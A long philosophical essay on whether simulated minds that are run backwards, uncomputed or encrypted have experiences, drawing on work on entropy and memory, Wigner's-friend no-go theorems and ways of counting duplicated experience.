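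The dancing-qualia argument is useful for encryption but not for a mind run backwards, because it depends on switching a replacement part into a working brain. If a tenth of the brain ran backwards while the rest ran forwards, that tenth would have to send its outputs before it received the inputs they depend on, so nobody could switch it in.

A defender of Corbin can reply that the table changes the sight bit at the wrong end. The three bits have eight possible histories, and the backward runs are the same eight histories read from right to left. If we change sight at the end where memory and action are blank, the action bit at the other end changes too, whichever end comes first in time. Read this way, the backward run has all the dependencies of the original program.

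The choice between these readings depends on what determines the direction of causation. An engineer who alters the machine's state partway through an uncomputation changes the states that come later in clock time. Chalmers's definition also concerns what a machine would do next, so on the most natural reading the backward run implements only the inverse program.

*Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (2024) describes a toy universe in which causation has a built-in direction. Given a suitable starting state, the other arrows of time follow from that direction. In such a universe, the engineer's test would be the right one. If causation instead gets its direction from rising entropy, an isolated reversible computer may have no causal direction of its own.

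An undriven Brownian computer doesn't meet Chalmers's condition, because it is as likely to step backward as forward from each state. A functionalist could relax the condition to require only that the machine never leave the program's path. But a machine that meets the relaxed condition for a program also meets it for the program's inverse. It would then be hard to say that the 500 forward crossings host experience but the 499 backward ones don't.

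Reversed experience does worst on this test. At the stage when her tongue hurts, the woman remembers lifting the cup and doesn't remember putting it down, whether the machine runs forwards or backwards. She believes the sip came first. A reversed experience would have to differ from the original in a way that none of her thoughts reflected. Functionalists who accept the dancing-qualia argument reject differences of that kind, so they have to conclude that the reversed run produces either the same experience or none.

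### Whether memory needs rising entropy

Some physicists think that memories can point only toward lower entropy, which would tie a mind's sense of time to heat. Maroney quotes Stephen Hawking's version of the argument, which is that recording something in a computer's memory increases total entropy, so computers form memories in the direction of time in which entropy rises. Hawking wrote that computer memories would work backwards in a universe where entropy was falling.

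The usual justification is Landauer's limit, since a memory has to be blank before it can record anything new. Maroney objects that the derivation assumes that entropy is rising in the surroundings. If one assumes that it is falling, the same mathematics makes kT ln 2 the maximum heat that resetting a bit can give off instead of the minimum.

Maroney also shows how a computer could work in such a universe. In a reversed film of a machine resetting a bit to 0, the bit starts at 0 and ends unpredictably at 0 or 1, which isn't a step in an ordinary program. But engineers in our world could build a machine designed to make such random changes while going through a program in reverse order. A reversed film of that machine would show the program running normally while entropy fell. Maroney concludes that any sequence of logical operations that is possible where entropy rises is also possible where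 it falls.

This undermines one reason for denying experience to an uncomputed mind, but it doesn't show that such a mind has experience, because Maroney's machine runs the original program in its original order, while an uncomputation runs the inverse.

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, come closer to Hawking's conclusion without relying on heat. They imagine a sealed box with two chambers and most of its particles on the left. A frictionless turnstile in the gap between the chambers turns one notch counterclockwise when a particle crosses to the right and one notch back when a particle returns. The difference between its current and starting positions gives the net number of particles that have crossed, and the difference between its current and final positions gives the net number still to cross. The turnstile therefore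 seems to serve as a memory of the future as well as the past.

To tell the two apart, Mlodinow and Brun consider moving the particles slightly. If we move them at the start, leaving most of them on the left, the turnstile still counts the crossings correctly. If we move them at the end and trace their motion back, they almost certainly fail to gather on the left. The turnstile can therefore "remember" only one exact future, so it isn't a memory of the future, because a memory must be able to record more than one thing.

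So even a perfectly reversible memory records times when entropy is lower. Mlodinow and Brun say that if the entropy of the universe began to fall, people would perceive time as running the other way and find that the second law still held.

Inside the simulation, coffee cools and steam spreads, so the sip lies toward the low-entropy end whichever way the machine runs. The woman remembers it on both passes, which fits the view that she has the same experience again. But Mlodinow and Brun test a memory by making changes at the low-entropy end. If someone changed a single bit at the point where the uncomputation starts, the simulated steam might never return to the cup. The result depends on which end we vary, as it did with the three bits.

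David Wolpert's work suggests that not all memories depend on entropy in the same way. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) describes his early distinction between memories like a computer's and memories like a photograph. A photograph carries information about the past only because the film was blank beforehand, and Wolpert argues that blanking a real memory increases entropy.

Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, distinguish three kinds of memory. Two of them can give information about the future as well as the past. The third, which in their view includes human memory, relies on the second law in every case they know of. If they are right, human memory depends on rising entropy. A simulated person's memory might need entropy to rise only inside the simulation, since the computer running it can store every bit reversibly.

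Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, warn that arguments of this kind easily become circular. For example, we might trust our records because entropy used to be lower, and believe that entropy used to be lower because of our records. The woman also can't use her memories to tell which way the machine is running, because they are the same in both directions.

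Maroney argues that if a mind's sense of time necessarily follows rising entropy, at least one aspect of experience doesn't depend only on a computer's states, and that if that sense comes from information processing, it has no necessary connection with entropy. Maroney suggests that any real connection may come from the biochemistry of living things, which exist only far from equilibrium.

A functionalist about the sense of time must hold that this sense comes from information processing, so the heat that a laptop gives off while uncomputing should make no difference. If Corbin is right that the woman feels the burn again when billiard balls retrace their paths, she should also feel it again when a laptop uncomputes her, even though the laptop's physics never runs in reverse. The exception is a functionalist who thinks that entropy gives causes their direction, because the laptop's heat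 would then help determine which program it was running.

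## Whether an experience that leaves no record took place

Once the machine has run backwards, the simulated woman's memory is exactly as it was before she lifted the cup, whatever she felt during the reversal. Nothing in the machine shows that she burned her tongue. One view is that the burn happened and she has lost every trace of it, while another is that undoing it so thoroughly means it never happened. Which view is right depends partly on whether her states in the middle of the run were definite, and a quantum computer can differ from a classical one in this respect.

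### Undoing definite states

Every bit in a classical reversible computer is 0 or 1 at every step, so halfway through the run an operator could copy the bits that represent the woman's pain to another memory without changing the originals. The uncomputation would still work, just as it does after Bennett's routine copies out an answer.

Even if a computation is undone and nobody copied its bits, they held particular values while it ran, just as a knight was briefly on another square even if the chess player took back the move. The operators can find out what those values were by running the program again from the same starting state.

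Classical undoing therefore looks like perfect amnesia. Some sedatives stop patients from remembering a procedure that they were awake for, and few people would conclude that the procedure can't have hurt. Undoing also removes the other traces, the equivalent of a bruise, but it's hard to see how removing a bruise could change what the patient felt earlier.

A quantum computer can work in the same way. If it starts in a definite state and runs the same program, its bits stay definite and copying them doesn't prevent the reversal. But if the mind is in a superposition, for instance because the woman looks at a qubit and sees 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, a copy that distinguishes the branches spoils the reversal, like the stray photon in the earlier example. The operators can learn what she saw or undo the observation, but not both. Some physicists conclude that if the operators can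 undo it, she didn't see anything definite.

Aaronson tells a story that he heard from the physicist John Preskill. Engineers have a quantum computer with human-level intelligence factor a 10,000-digit number and ask whether it felt itself branching into many copies as it worked. It answers that it might have known before, but now it can't remember. Any memory that differed between the branches would have stopped them from interfering and ruined the calculation.

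### Untorture and Schrödinger's cat

Aaronson expected people to object that his arrow-of-time condition would permit torturing a reversible program, even one that pleaded for its life. He replied by asking what killing or torturing it would mean, since its operators could restore a dead program from a backup or rewind a tortured one. Rewinding would erase the program's memories of the torture and "uncompute" the torture itself, which he suggested calling "untorture". He concluded that moral acts have irreversible consequences only in irreversible systems.

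Aaronson made a similar point about Schrödinger's cat, which a radioactive atom and a vial of poison put into a superposition of alive and dead. He claims that the experiment involves no cruelty. To prove that the cat was in a superposition, the experimenters would have to distinguish the combination "alive + dead" from the combination "alive − dead". Anyone who could do that could also bring the cat back to life.

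A little algebra shows why. Leaving out an overall scale factor, the dead cat's state is

dead = (alive + dead) − (alive − dead).

Reversing the sign of the second combination gives

(alive + dead) + (alive − dead) = alive.

A device that can tell the combinations apart without leaving a record can also reverse the sign of one of them. Aaronson therefore asks in what sense the cat was ever dead, since killing normally means doing something irreversible.

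This argument works well for death, which we usually think of as permanent, but less well for pain. If the poison hurts the cat for a minute before killing it, the possibility of reviving the cat doesn't seem to change what that minute was like. To show that there was no cruelty, Aaronson needs his further claim that a system under such precise control has no experiences at all.

Aaronson's audience also discussed whether destroying every record of the Holocaust would mean that it never happened. He accepted that his view had this implication, but stressed that destroying every record would take far more than burning books, destroying museum exhibits and silencing witnesses. The exact arrangement of the air and soil would still contain traces, and so would the light that left the Earth at the time, which is now more than 80 light-years away. To erase those traces, someone would have to run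 history backwards in the whole region around the Earth. He said that we have no experience of anything like this outside certain quantum interference experiments.

### What the operators could know

Commenters on *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 LessWrong post about the talk, disagreed about what the operators of a reversed run could learn from it. One commenter thought the puzzle made little sense, because a computer has to give answers to affect the world, and giving an answer is irreversible.

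Another reader suggested simulating a person who writes out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. The operators would record what was on the simulated paper and then reverse the simulation. The first reader objected that if the operators still have the proof, they haven't fully reversed the run, and if they don't, they know nothing about what happened during it. The second replied that the operators know the complete state of the simulation at every moment, so they can read the paper without disturbing anything.

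With Bennett's routine, the operators can copy out the proof and then uncompute the mathematician. The proof is then all that remains of the afternoon the mathematician spent on it. This also works on a quantum computer, as long as every branch contains the same proof.

To know the state at every moment without looking, as suggested, the operators would have to calculate it, and calculating a mathematician's thoughts step by step is another simulation of the mathematician. If they keep that calculation, a record exists. If they undo it as well, the original question applies to the second simulation.

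### Deutsch's observer

A mind in a superposition could leave a note that it had seen something, as long as the note didn't reveal what, because the operators can copy anything that all the branches share. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, proposed an experiment of this kind in 1985. *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, 2022) quotes his description at length.

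Deutsch was developing Eugene Wigner's 1961 thought experiment, in which Wigner's friend is in a superposition of seeing two different results. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that the friend had been in suspended animation until Wigner asked about the result.

Deutsch replaced the friend with a machine that thinks like a human being and stores its perceptions and memories in microscopic, well-isolated parts. The machine looks at a qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. It writes a note certifying that it has exactly one of the two values in mind, without saying which. The experimenters then reverse the observation but leave the note alone.

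| Stage | Qubit and observer | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (0 + 1)/√2, with the observer ready | Blank |
| After looking | (0 and "saw 0" + 1 and "saw 1")/√2 | "I know one value" |
| After the reversal | (0 + 1)/√2, with the observer ready | "I know one value" |

An interference measurement can then confirm that the qubit is back in its original superposition. The observer has evidence that they knew only one value, although the interference requires both. Deutsch concluded that more than one copy of the observer had existed and that the copies had merged. He thought this would establish Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch.

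Wiseman and colleagues accept Deutsch's mathematics but object to his use of the note. The reversal works only if the note is identical in both branches, down to the last atom. An observer who was really thinking about a 0 might add a comma that it would have left out for a 1, which would ruin the experiment. The observer can avoid this only by committing to a particular message beforehand. Wiseman and colleagues think this would amount to pressing a button that prints the same words whatever the observer experienced.

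That seems too dismissive, because a computer could write a one-bit note about its memory, "yes" if the memory holds a 0 or a 1 and "no" if it is still blank. The note would be the same in both branches but different if the observer had never looked. Wiseman and colleagues discuss a similar check by a second quantum computer, and reply that anyone who trusts it already assumes that quantum theory describes the experiment correctly. Even with that assumption, the note would show only that the machine's memory had held a value, so Aaronson could accept it and still deny that anybody saw anything.

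The operators could treat pain in the same way. If the simulated woman burns her tongue in every branch, they can copy out the fact that she was in pain and still undo everything else. So even if an observer in a superposition never saw a definite 0 or 1, there could still have been a definite fact about pain that every branch shared.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Wiseman and colleagues wanted a test that didn't rely on a note or assume that quantum theory is always correct. They adapted a 2020 theorem by Kok-Wei Bong, Cavalcanti, Wiseman and others, which combines Wigner's friend with a test of the kind the physicist John Bell introduced in 1964.

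A source sends one of two entangled particles to Bob and the other to Charlie, who works in a sealed laboratory that Alice controls. Charlie measures the particle and gets +1 or −1. Alice then chooses at random whether to ask Charlie for the result and adopt it as her own, or to reverse Charlie's measurement and measure the particle herself in a different way. Bob, far away, also chooses at random between two measurements. They repeat the experiment many times.

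The 2020 paper made three assumptions, together called Local Friendliness. Wiseman and colleagues use a later version with two. The first is that Charlie's result is a single fact for everyone, even in the runs where Alice erases it. The second is that Alice's and Bob's choices aren't correlated with anything relevant outside their future light cones, the regions that a light signal from each choice could reach. So Alice's choice can't be correlated with what Charlie saw earlier or with what Bob sees far away.

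Write A₁ and A₂ for Alice's results under her two options, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. Each is +1 or −1, and angle brackets stand for averages. The assumptions imply

−⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2.

To see why, suppose first that all four results exist in every run. The expression for one run is then

A₁(B₂ − B₁) − A₂(B₁ + B₂).

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, it's the other way round. Either way the total can't exceed 2, so the average can't either.

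Bell's original theorem assumed that results exist in advance like this. Local Friendliness requires only that Charlie's result exists, which fixes A₁. One can always assign values to the other three without changing any of the averages. For each of Charlie's results, one picks each value of A₂ as often as it really occurs, then picks values for B₁ and B₂ separately, each as often as it occurs with that A₂. The formula never multiplies B₁ by B₂, so the relationship between them doesn't matter. The limit of 2 therefore still holds.

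Quantum theory predicts that each of the four terms can contribute about 0.71, for a total of 2√2, or about 2.83. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) describes the theorem as being as rigorous as Bell's, because it is precise, doesn't depend on any particular theory, and is testable in principle.

A violation means little unless Charlie counts as an observer. In the 2020 experiment, the path of a single photon served as Charlie, and few people would call that an observer. Wiseman and colleagues acknowledge that no one could plausibly reverse a human being, so they give the role to QUALL-E, an imaginary human-level AI running on a quantum computer. They also replace the assumption about Charlie's result with three assumptions about thoughts. With the assumption about choices and two about technology, they have six assumptions, each of which conflicts with some existing approach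 to quantum theory.

| Assumption | What it says | An approach that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | An experimenter's random choice isn't correlated with relevant events outside its future light cone | Bohmian mechanics, which adds hidden variables to quantum theory |
| Physicalism | Every thought supervenes on a physical process in a limited region of space and time | A version of many-worlds in which minds are not part of the physical world |
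| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are real without qualification, not just relative to a branch or a person | Everett's many-worlds; QBism, which treats quantum theory as a guide to one agent's experiences |
| Friendliness | Anyone who shows at least my level of intelligence in open-ended conversation has thoughts, and those they communicate are as real as mine | Theories in which superpositions collapse spontaneously |
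| Human-level AI | A digital computer can run it | Roger Penrose's theory that human intelligence isn't computable |
| Universal quantum computing | It is possible on a very large scale and at high speed | A model by Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen in which consciousness causes collapse |

If the experiment works and gives a total above 2, at least one of the first four assumptions is false, but that wouldn't show that QUALL-E's erased thoughts never occurred. If Bohmian mechanics is right, QUALL-E saw one definite value, but influences can travel faster than light. If Everett is right, it saw 0 in one branch and 1 in another. Someone who rejects Friendliness can say its thoughts were never as real as ours, whether or not Alice reversed them.

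Časlav Brukner's *A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts* (2018), which inspired this line of work, refers to observers' "immediate experiences" and suggests that a physical theory may allow only facts relative to an observer. Wiseman and colleagues write about thoughts instead, to avoid arguments about what consciousness is and whether a machine could have it.

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that they can avoid those arguments. He thinks their reasons for the assumptions may not hold if "thoughtful" means only having human-level cognitive ability, and suggests replacing it with "conscious". The distinction matters here because Searle, for example, could grant that QUALL-E converses as well as any human and still deny that it has experiences. Kent also argues that the proof needs a further assumption to rule out changes in the number of thoughtful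 agents between phases of the experiment. He thinks such changes could happen even in versions of quantum theory with only one world.

### How close anyone is to the experiment

Wiseman and colleagues start from a common estimate that human-level thought takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. They estimate that running one second of it reversibly would require more than 10¹⁹ logical qubits, each made from roughly a thousand physical qubits for error correction, and about 10¹⁴ successive layers of gates. At 189 microseconds per layer, that second of thought would take almost 600 years, and undoing it would take as long again.

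Bob must also be far enough away that no light signal can connect his choice to Alice's result in time, which at that speed means hundreds of light-years. Wiseman and colleagues think faster hardware, better error correction and a program suited to the task might together bring QUALL-E up to human speed. Bob could then be about a light-second away, roughly three-quarters of the distance to the Moon.

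Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) point out in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* that artificial intelligence has advanced remarkably since the proposal, but quantum computers lag far behind. The October review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) places the full experiment "in the realm of science fiction" for the foreseeable future.

Physicists are testing larger and more complicated friends. In *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024) used a statistic called the branch factor to measure how much a group of qubits resembles an observer. They found violations with a friend whose branch factor was 16, compared with 0 for the photon. They also cite a proof that a reversed friend can't be aware of having been reversed. The proof relies on the rule that signals can't travel faster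 than light.

Laux and Cavalcanti made their friends behave like simple agents and ran them on an IBM quantum computer. The simplest agent flips a switch or leaves it alone, depending on what it sees. The most complex one records a qubit's value, uses the value to decide how much to bet on a second measurement, and collects any winnings. In about half the runs, the computer then reversed everything the agent had done, including the bet.

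The simplest agent reached a total of 2.47 and the betting agent 2.31, both above the limit of 2. The betting agent's program is longer, and its extra gates probably added noise. Other loopholes remain, because a single chip simulated all the participants and also generated the choices that were supposed to be independent. Mistakes in reading Charlie's record raise the limit by four times the error rate, so the betting agent's total would no longer be significantly above the limit if more than about 7 per cent of the readings were wrong.

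Readers can doubt that two qubits of memory can observe anything, and Laux and Cavalcanti don't claim that their agents are equivalent to human observers. But anyone who dismisses the result for this reason should explain what else an observer needs. Laux and Cavalcanti also allow that the violations might stop before the friend reaches human level, if new physics comes into play with observers, as Wigner originally thought.

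### Whether a reversed measurement has a result

Żukowski and Markiewicz (2020), in *Physics and Metaphysics of Wigner's Friends*, think the debate rests on a mistake about measurement. They divide a measurement into two stages. First, the measuring device becomes correlated with the system, which someone could in principle reverse. Then decoherence spreads the information into the surroundings, and the measurement has a result only after that. If Alice can reverse her friend's measurement, it has completed only the first stage, so it had no result for her to erase.

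They support this with an argument about three friends, who each make a reversible measurement on one of three entangled qubits. Suppose that these measurements have results f₁, f₂ and f₃. Three outside experimenters then measure the friends together with their qubits, in a way that erases the friends' results, and get w₁, w₂ and w₃. Every result is +1 or −1. For the entangled state they choose, quantum theory predicts that

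w₁w₂w₃ = 1.

If the friends' results obey the same predictions as ordinary ones, it also follows that

w₁f₂f₃ = f₁w₂f₃ = f₁f₂w₃ = −1.

Multiplying the last three products together gives

w₁w₂w₃ × (f₁f₂f₃)² = −1.

Since w₁w₂w₃ is 1, the square of f₁f₂f₃ would have to be −1. That is impossible, because f₁f₂f₃ is either 1 or −1.

The argument assumes that the friends' results obey the same predictions as ordinary ones. To check that w₁f₂f₃ is −1, someone would have to read the second and third friends' results instead of erasing them. Nobody could check all three products in the same run, and in the run the argument describes, nobody checks any of them. A defender of the erased results can therefore say that they existed but didn't satisfy all three equations. The contradiction excludes results that behave just like ordinary ones, but not every kind of definite perception.

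In *A no-go theorem for the persistent reality of Wigner's friend's perception*, Allard Guérin, Baumann and colleagues (2020) consider a single friend at two times. She measures a particle and sees a result. Wigner then measures her whole laboratory, treating it as a quantum system, and afterwards her record may or may not match what she saw. They ask how likely each combination of her earlier and later perceptions is.

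For most measurements Wigner could make on his friend's laboratory, no set of probabilities for what she perceives before and after can both match the predictions of quantum theory without collapse at each separate time and depend linearly on the initial state of the particle she measured. In one of the exceptions, her perception has a 50 per cent chance of changing even if Wigner's measurement leaves the quantum state of her laboratory exactly as it was.

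Allard Guérin and colleagues conclude that the friend's two perceptions can't "share the same reality" unless one of the requirements is wrong. Bohmian mechanics, for example, gives her memory a definite value at every moment and drops the linear rule. They also ask whether she is still the same agent after Wigner's measurement, though they think it would be hard to justify saying she isn't, since the earlier and later friends share so many memories. Their theorem concerns combining the two perceptions, so she could still have perceived something definite each time.

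### Whether undoing suffering removes it

Suppose the operators simulate a man in agony from three o'clock until four and then undo that hour of computation. Afterwards, he has no bad memories or trauma, and the machine is in the same state as if the simulation had never run.

Someone could argue that the operators have done no wrong because nothing bad remains. Daniel Freeman, one of Aaronson's readers, came close to this position. He thought a copy of himself on an isolated quantum computer would experience a conversation just as he does, but he couldn't see how running a reversible torture simulation would be any more despicable than writing down its initial conditions.

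One possible reason is that the initial conditions already determine everything that will happen. But this is also true of an ordinary simulation on a laptop, and most people who think such simulations can suffer believe that running one is much worse than writing it down. Freeman needs to explain why reversibility matters. Aaronson has an explanation, since he denies that a reversible simulation has experiences, but on his view there was no suffering to undo.

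The argument that undoing the computation removes only the memory starts from the fact that pain is bad while it lasts. If the machine is classical, the operators could pause it at half past three and find the man's agony recorded in definite bits. Nothing they do after four o'clock can change what those bits were at half past three.

Suppose that a power cut at four o'clock stops the operators from undoing the hour. If undoing it would have made it true that he never suffered, then whether he is suffering at half past three depends on whether the power stays on until after four. This is hard to believe for the reason Somers gave in the case of Alice and the coin flip, which is that the events before the flip are the same either way. If one says instead that he does suffer at half past three and the operators remove the suffering later, "remove" seems to mean only that they get rid of its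 effects.

Wiseman and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an undone experience matters to the one who has it. They point out that QUALL-E might object to losing a second or so of its life, or fear that the reversal would be unpleasant. It might even think the reversal would destroy it and create a new QUALL-E. They would require its consent and an ethics committee's approval, and might have to let it withdraw from any run before Alice reversed it.

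Undoing torture removes much of what makes it terrible, including the injuries, the lasting fear and, if the victim died, the death. An undone hour of torture is therefore less bad than one with lasting effects. But someone who thinks the man suffered during a classical run has no good reason to think that undoing the run removes the pain itself.

On a quantum computer, the case for saying that the man suffered depends on whether he feels the same thing in every branch. If he is in agony in one branch and comfortable in another, someone who follows Żukowski and Markiewicz can say that there was never a fact about which of the two he felt, while an Everettian will say that one copy of him suffered. If he is in agony in every branch, the operators could have recorded that without preventing the reversal, so the case for saying that he suffered is as strong as it would be on a classical computer.

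## How much experience each kind of run would contain

If undoing an hour of agony doesn't remove it, it is still unclear how much agony there was. The machine ran the man's hour once forwards and once backwards, which might make one hour of pain or two. Encryption raises a similar question, because an encrypted machine does thousands of times as much arithmetic to simulate the same hour.

One simulated day in a woman's life, starting at six in the morning, could be run in four ways. A plain run executes the program on an ordinary chip, and an encrypted run uses the same chip but executes the program under fully homomorphic encryption. The other two runs use an ideal reversible machine, which gives off almost no heat. In the first of these, the operators follow Bennett's routine, which means they run the day, copy out a letter that the woman wrote, and uncompute everything else. In the second,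 they run the day and undo it without copying anything.

### Whether repeating an experience adds to it

Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. The only explicit opinion he found in the literature was Arnold Zuboff's, which favoured Unification.

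Bostrom argues for Duplication on moral grounds. He says Unification would make it harmless to copy a brain in severe pain, and would make ethics pointless if the universe is infinite. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent any pain.

A member called Bruno dismissed this argument as wishful thinking in a 2008 mailing-list discussion. He argued that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. He is right that an unwelcome consequence doesn't make a thesis false. But his defense of ethics depends on how often things happen, which is close to counting duplicates.

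Bostrom's other argument, which doesn't rely on ethics, is stronger because it shows that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will measure 3.1 whatever the true value is. We can still trust our reading because, if 2.7 is correct, far more observers get 2.7 than 3.1. If identical experiences count only once, this advantage disappears, since each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 occurs exactly once.

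Bostrom wrote about duplicate brains, not repeated runs of one program. But he included duplicates that lived millions of years ago, and a second run of the same day on the same computer seems no different in principle.

### Seven ways to count

The table gives the amount of experience in each run, with the plain run as 1.

| What one counts | Plain | Encrypted | Reversible, letter kept | Run, then undone | Who suggests the rule |
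|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct computations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Zuboff |
| Forward passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Inference from Bostrom |
| Every pass | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Corbin |
| Physical operations | 1 | About 12,000 | About 2 | About 2 | Inference from estimates of digital populations |
| Energy dissipated | 1 | About 12,000 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Inference |
| Irreversible records | 1 | 1 | Close to 0 | 0 | Aaronson, in part |
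| Description length | 1 | About 2⁻¹²⁸ | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | A LessWrong commenter, for the encrypted run |

Zuboff, Bostrom and Corbin didn't discuss these four runs, so the entries in their rows are also inferences from what they wrote.

Someone who counts distinct computations counts each run as 1, because every run goes through the same day. If anyone has already run that day, running it again adds nothing to the total. Finney's doubts about the Brownian computer are close to this view, though he didn't propose a rule for adding up experience.

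Counting only forward passes combines Duplication with the view that a backward run implements only the inverse program. This method also gives every run a count of 1, but a second plain run tomorrow would bring the total to 2. Corbin would count the backward run too.

The row for physical operations adapts a method used to estimate the scale of digital minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that Bostrom in 2003 and Joe Carlsmith in 2025 used numbers of basic operations for such estimates. Counting operations avoids having to decide which processes are separate individuals. Shiller treats the count as a measure of cognitive work and lists the scale of welfare separately, so using it to measure experience is a further step.

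The figure of 12,000 comes from the slowdown that Jayashankar and colleagues measured with an encrypted language model, and it depends heavily on engineering. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports cutting the time to generate one encrypted token with a small model from 4,715 seconds to 544 on a single chip. One change, storing earlier results for reuse, reduced the bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072. If operations measured experience, a similar improvement to the woman's machine would, oddly, remove most of her day without changing any of her thoughts.

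*Which computations do I care about*, an essay written mostly in 2013, defends a principle that supports the opposite conclusion. Under this principle, two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. Doubling the thickness of the wires in an electronic brain would therefore not change its moral weight, and neither would extra arithmetic that the mind can't detect.

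Measuring experience by clock time leads to a similar problem. At a slowdown of 12,000, an hour-long headache takes 500 days. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists whether objective or experienced duration matters as an open question. Experienced duration is the better choice here, because the woman's thoughts slow down along with her headache, so she has no more moments of pain than in a plain run. Encrypted computing is also getting faster. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) announced an encrypted language model that produces two tokens a second, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. If clock time mattered, a faster chip would make the headache less bad even though it felt exactly the same, which would be strange.

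No one seems to defend energy as a measure of experience. If it were the measure, a wasteful power supply would make the woman's day count as more experience. The encrypted entry rests on the assumption that the chip draws about the same power throughout, so 12,000 times the running time means 12,000 times the energy.

Under Aaronson's full proposal, none of the four runs contains experience, because digital computers have the clean abstraction layer that he thinks rules it out. The table uses only his condition about irreversible records. An ordinary chip sheds heat during the plain and encrypted runs, while the reversible machine leaves at most a letter. Daniel Freeman, a reader of Aaronson's, preferred a scale to a sharp line. He imagined increasingly close links between a simulation and the outside world, from a detector that disturbs one carbon atom in a simulated eyeball to a microphone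 for talking to the simulated people. On such a scale, keeping the letter would count for a little more than keeping nothing.

The description-length entry for the encrypted run assumes that a 128-bit key has to be included in the description. In the reversible runs, a program could pick out the day from the forward pass or, with a few extra instructions, from the backward pass. The backward pass therefore adds between 0 and 1 day of experience.

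An entry below 1 means a smaller quantity of experience, not a fainter experience. Bostrom drew the same distinction for computers built from unreliable parts, which he thought could host a fractional number of minds. He explained that 0.3 of a pain is less pain in the same sense that one person's pain is less than two people's. The person who has it wouldn't notice any difference from a whole pain.

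### When the morning runs eight times

In slides, Bennett compares his routine for keeping a result to laying a row of stepping stones across a river and then removing them. Each stone is a saved state, and the machine can place or remove one only while the stone before it is in place.

In 1989 Charles Bennett described a way to run a reversible computation with less memory. The machine clears some intermediate results early, by running the steps that produced them backward, and recomputes them when it needs them. This means running parts of the program repeatedly.

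Suppose the operators divide the woman's day into eight stretches of three hours. The machine computes the first half of the day, then the second half, and then undoes the first half to free its memory. It handles each half and each quarter in the same way. Every halving replaces one task with three smaller ones, so three halvings produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 passes.

| Part of the day | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
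|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 a.m. to noon | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Noon to 3 p.m. | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 p.m. to 9 p.m. | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 p.m. to midnight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole day | 14 | 13 | 27 |

The machine never holds more than four saved states at once, not counting the starting state. Saving all eight states and then removing the first seven would take only 15 passes but twice as much memory.

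If the woman burns her tongue at breakfast, counting distinct computations gives one burn, counting forward passes gives four, and counting every pass gives eight. By the same three counts, the whole day contains 1, 1.75 or about 3.4 days of experience. She can't tell which count is right, because at the end she remembers one breakfast and one burn.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the question of whether experiences would merge if a computer alternated between separate computations. A machine using Bennett's method returns to breakfast after computing dinner, but each pass over breakfast uses only the states saved for that part of the day. Nothing from dinner gets into it, so if there are several experiences of breakfast, each feels like the first.

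Whether there are several streams of experience depends on what makes two runs separate. Bostrom imagined a computer made of copper wires, with a thin sheet of insulation inserted lengthwise through every wire and component. The insulation leaves two computers side by side, both running the same mind. He argued that the second stream of experience begins once the insulation is in place, because each half could then respond to different inputs without affecting the other.

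The repeated breakfasts pass a similar test, because an engineer who altered a bit during the third run would change that run but not the first two. Someone who accepts Duplication therefore has good reason to say that the morning contains more experience than the night, in the sense that the experience happens more often.

The imbalance grows with the number of stretches. With 1,024 stretches, the first 84 seconds of the day would run 1,024 times and the last 84 seconds once. The operators would have simulated the same 84 seconds over and over, and the imbalance sounds less absurd as a description of what they did than as a fact about one woman's day.

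Counting only forward passes is harder than it looks in the table. Bennett designed the method for ordinary programs, which erase information as they run. To run such a program reversibly for three hours and save the final state, the machine has to go forward through the three hours and then back, as in his original routine. To remove a saved state, it has to compute that state again, cancel the copy, and go back. Each of the 27 passes, including those labelled "backward", therefore contains one run in the program's normal order and one in reverse, so breakfast would run forwards eight times instead of four.

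On a quantum computer, chance can also affect the number of runs. Craig Gidney, who writes about quantum algorithms, describes a way to clear a stored result by measuring it. The measurement can introduce an error that the machine has to correct later, but when it doesn't, the machine can skip uncomputing. For someone who counts every pass, the number of burns would depend partly on random measurement results.

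### The option that the machine computes and throws away

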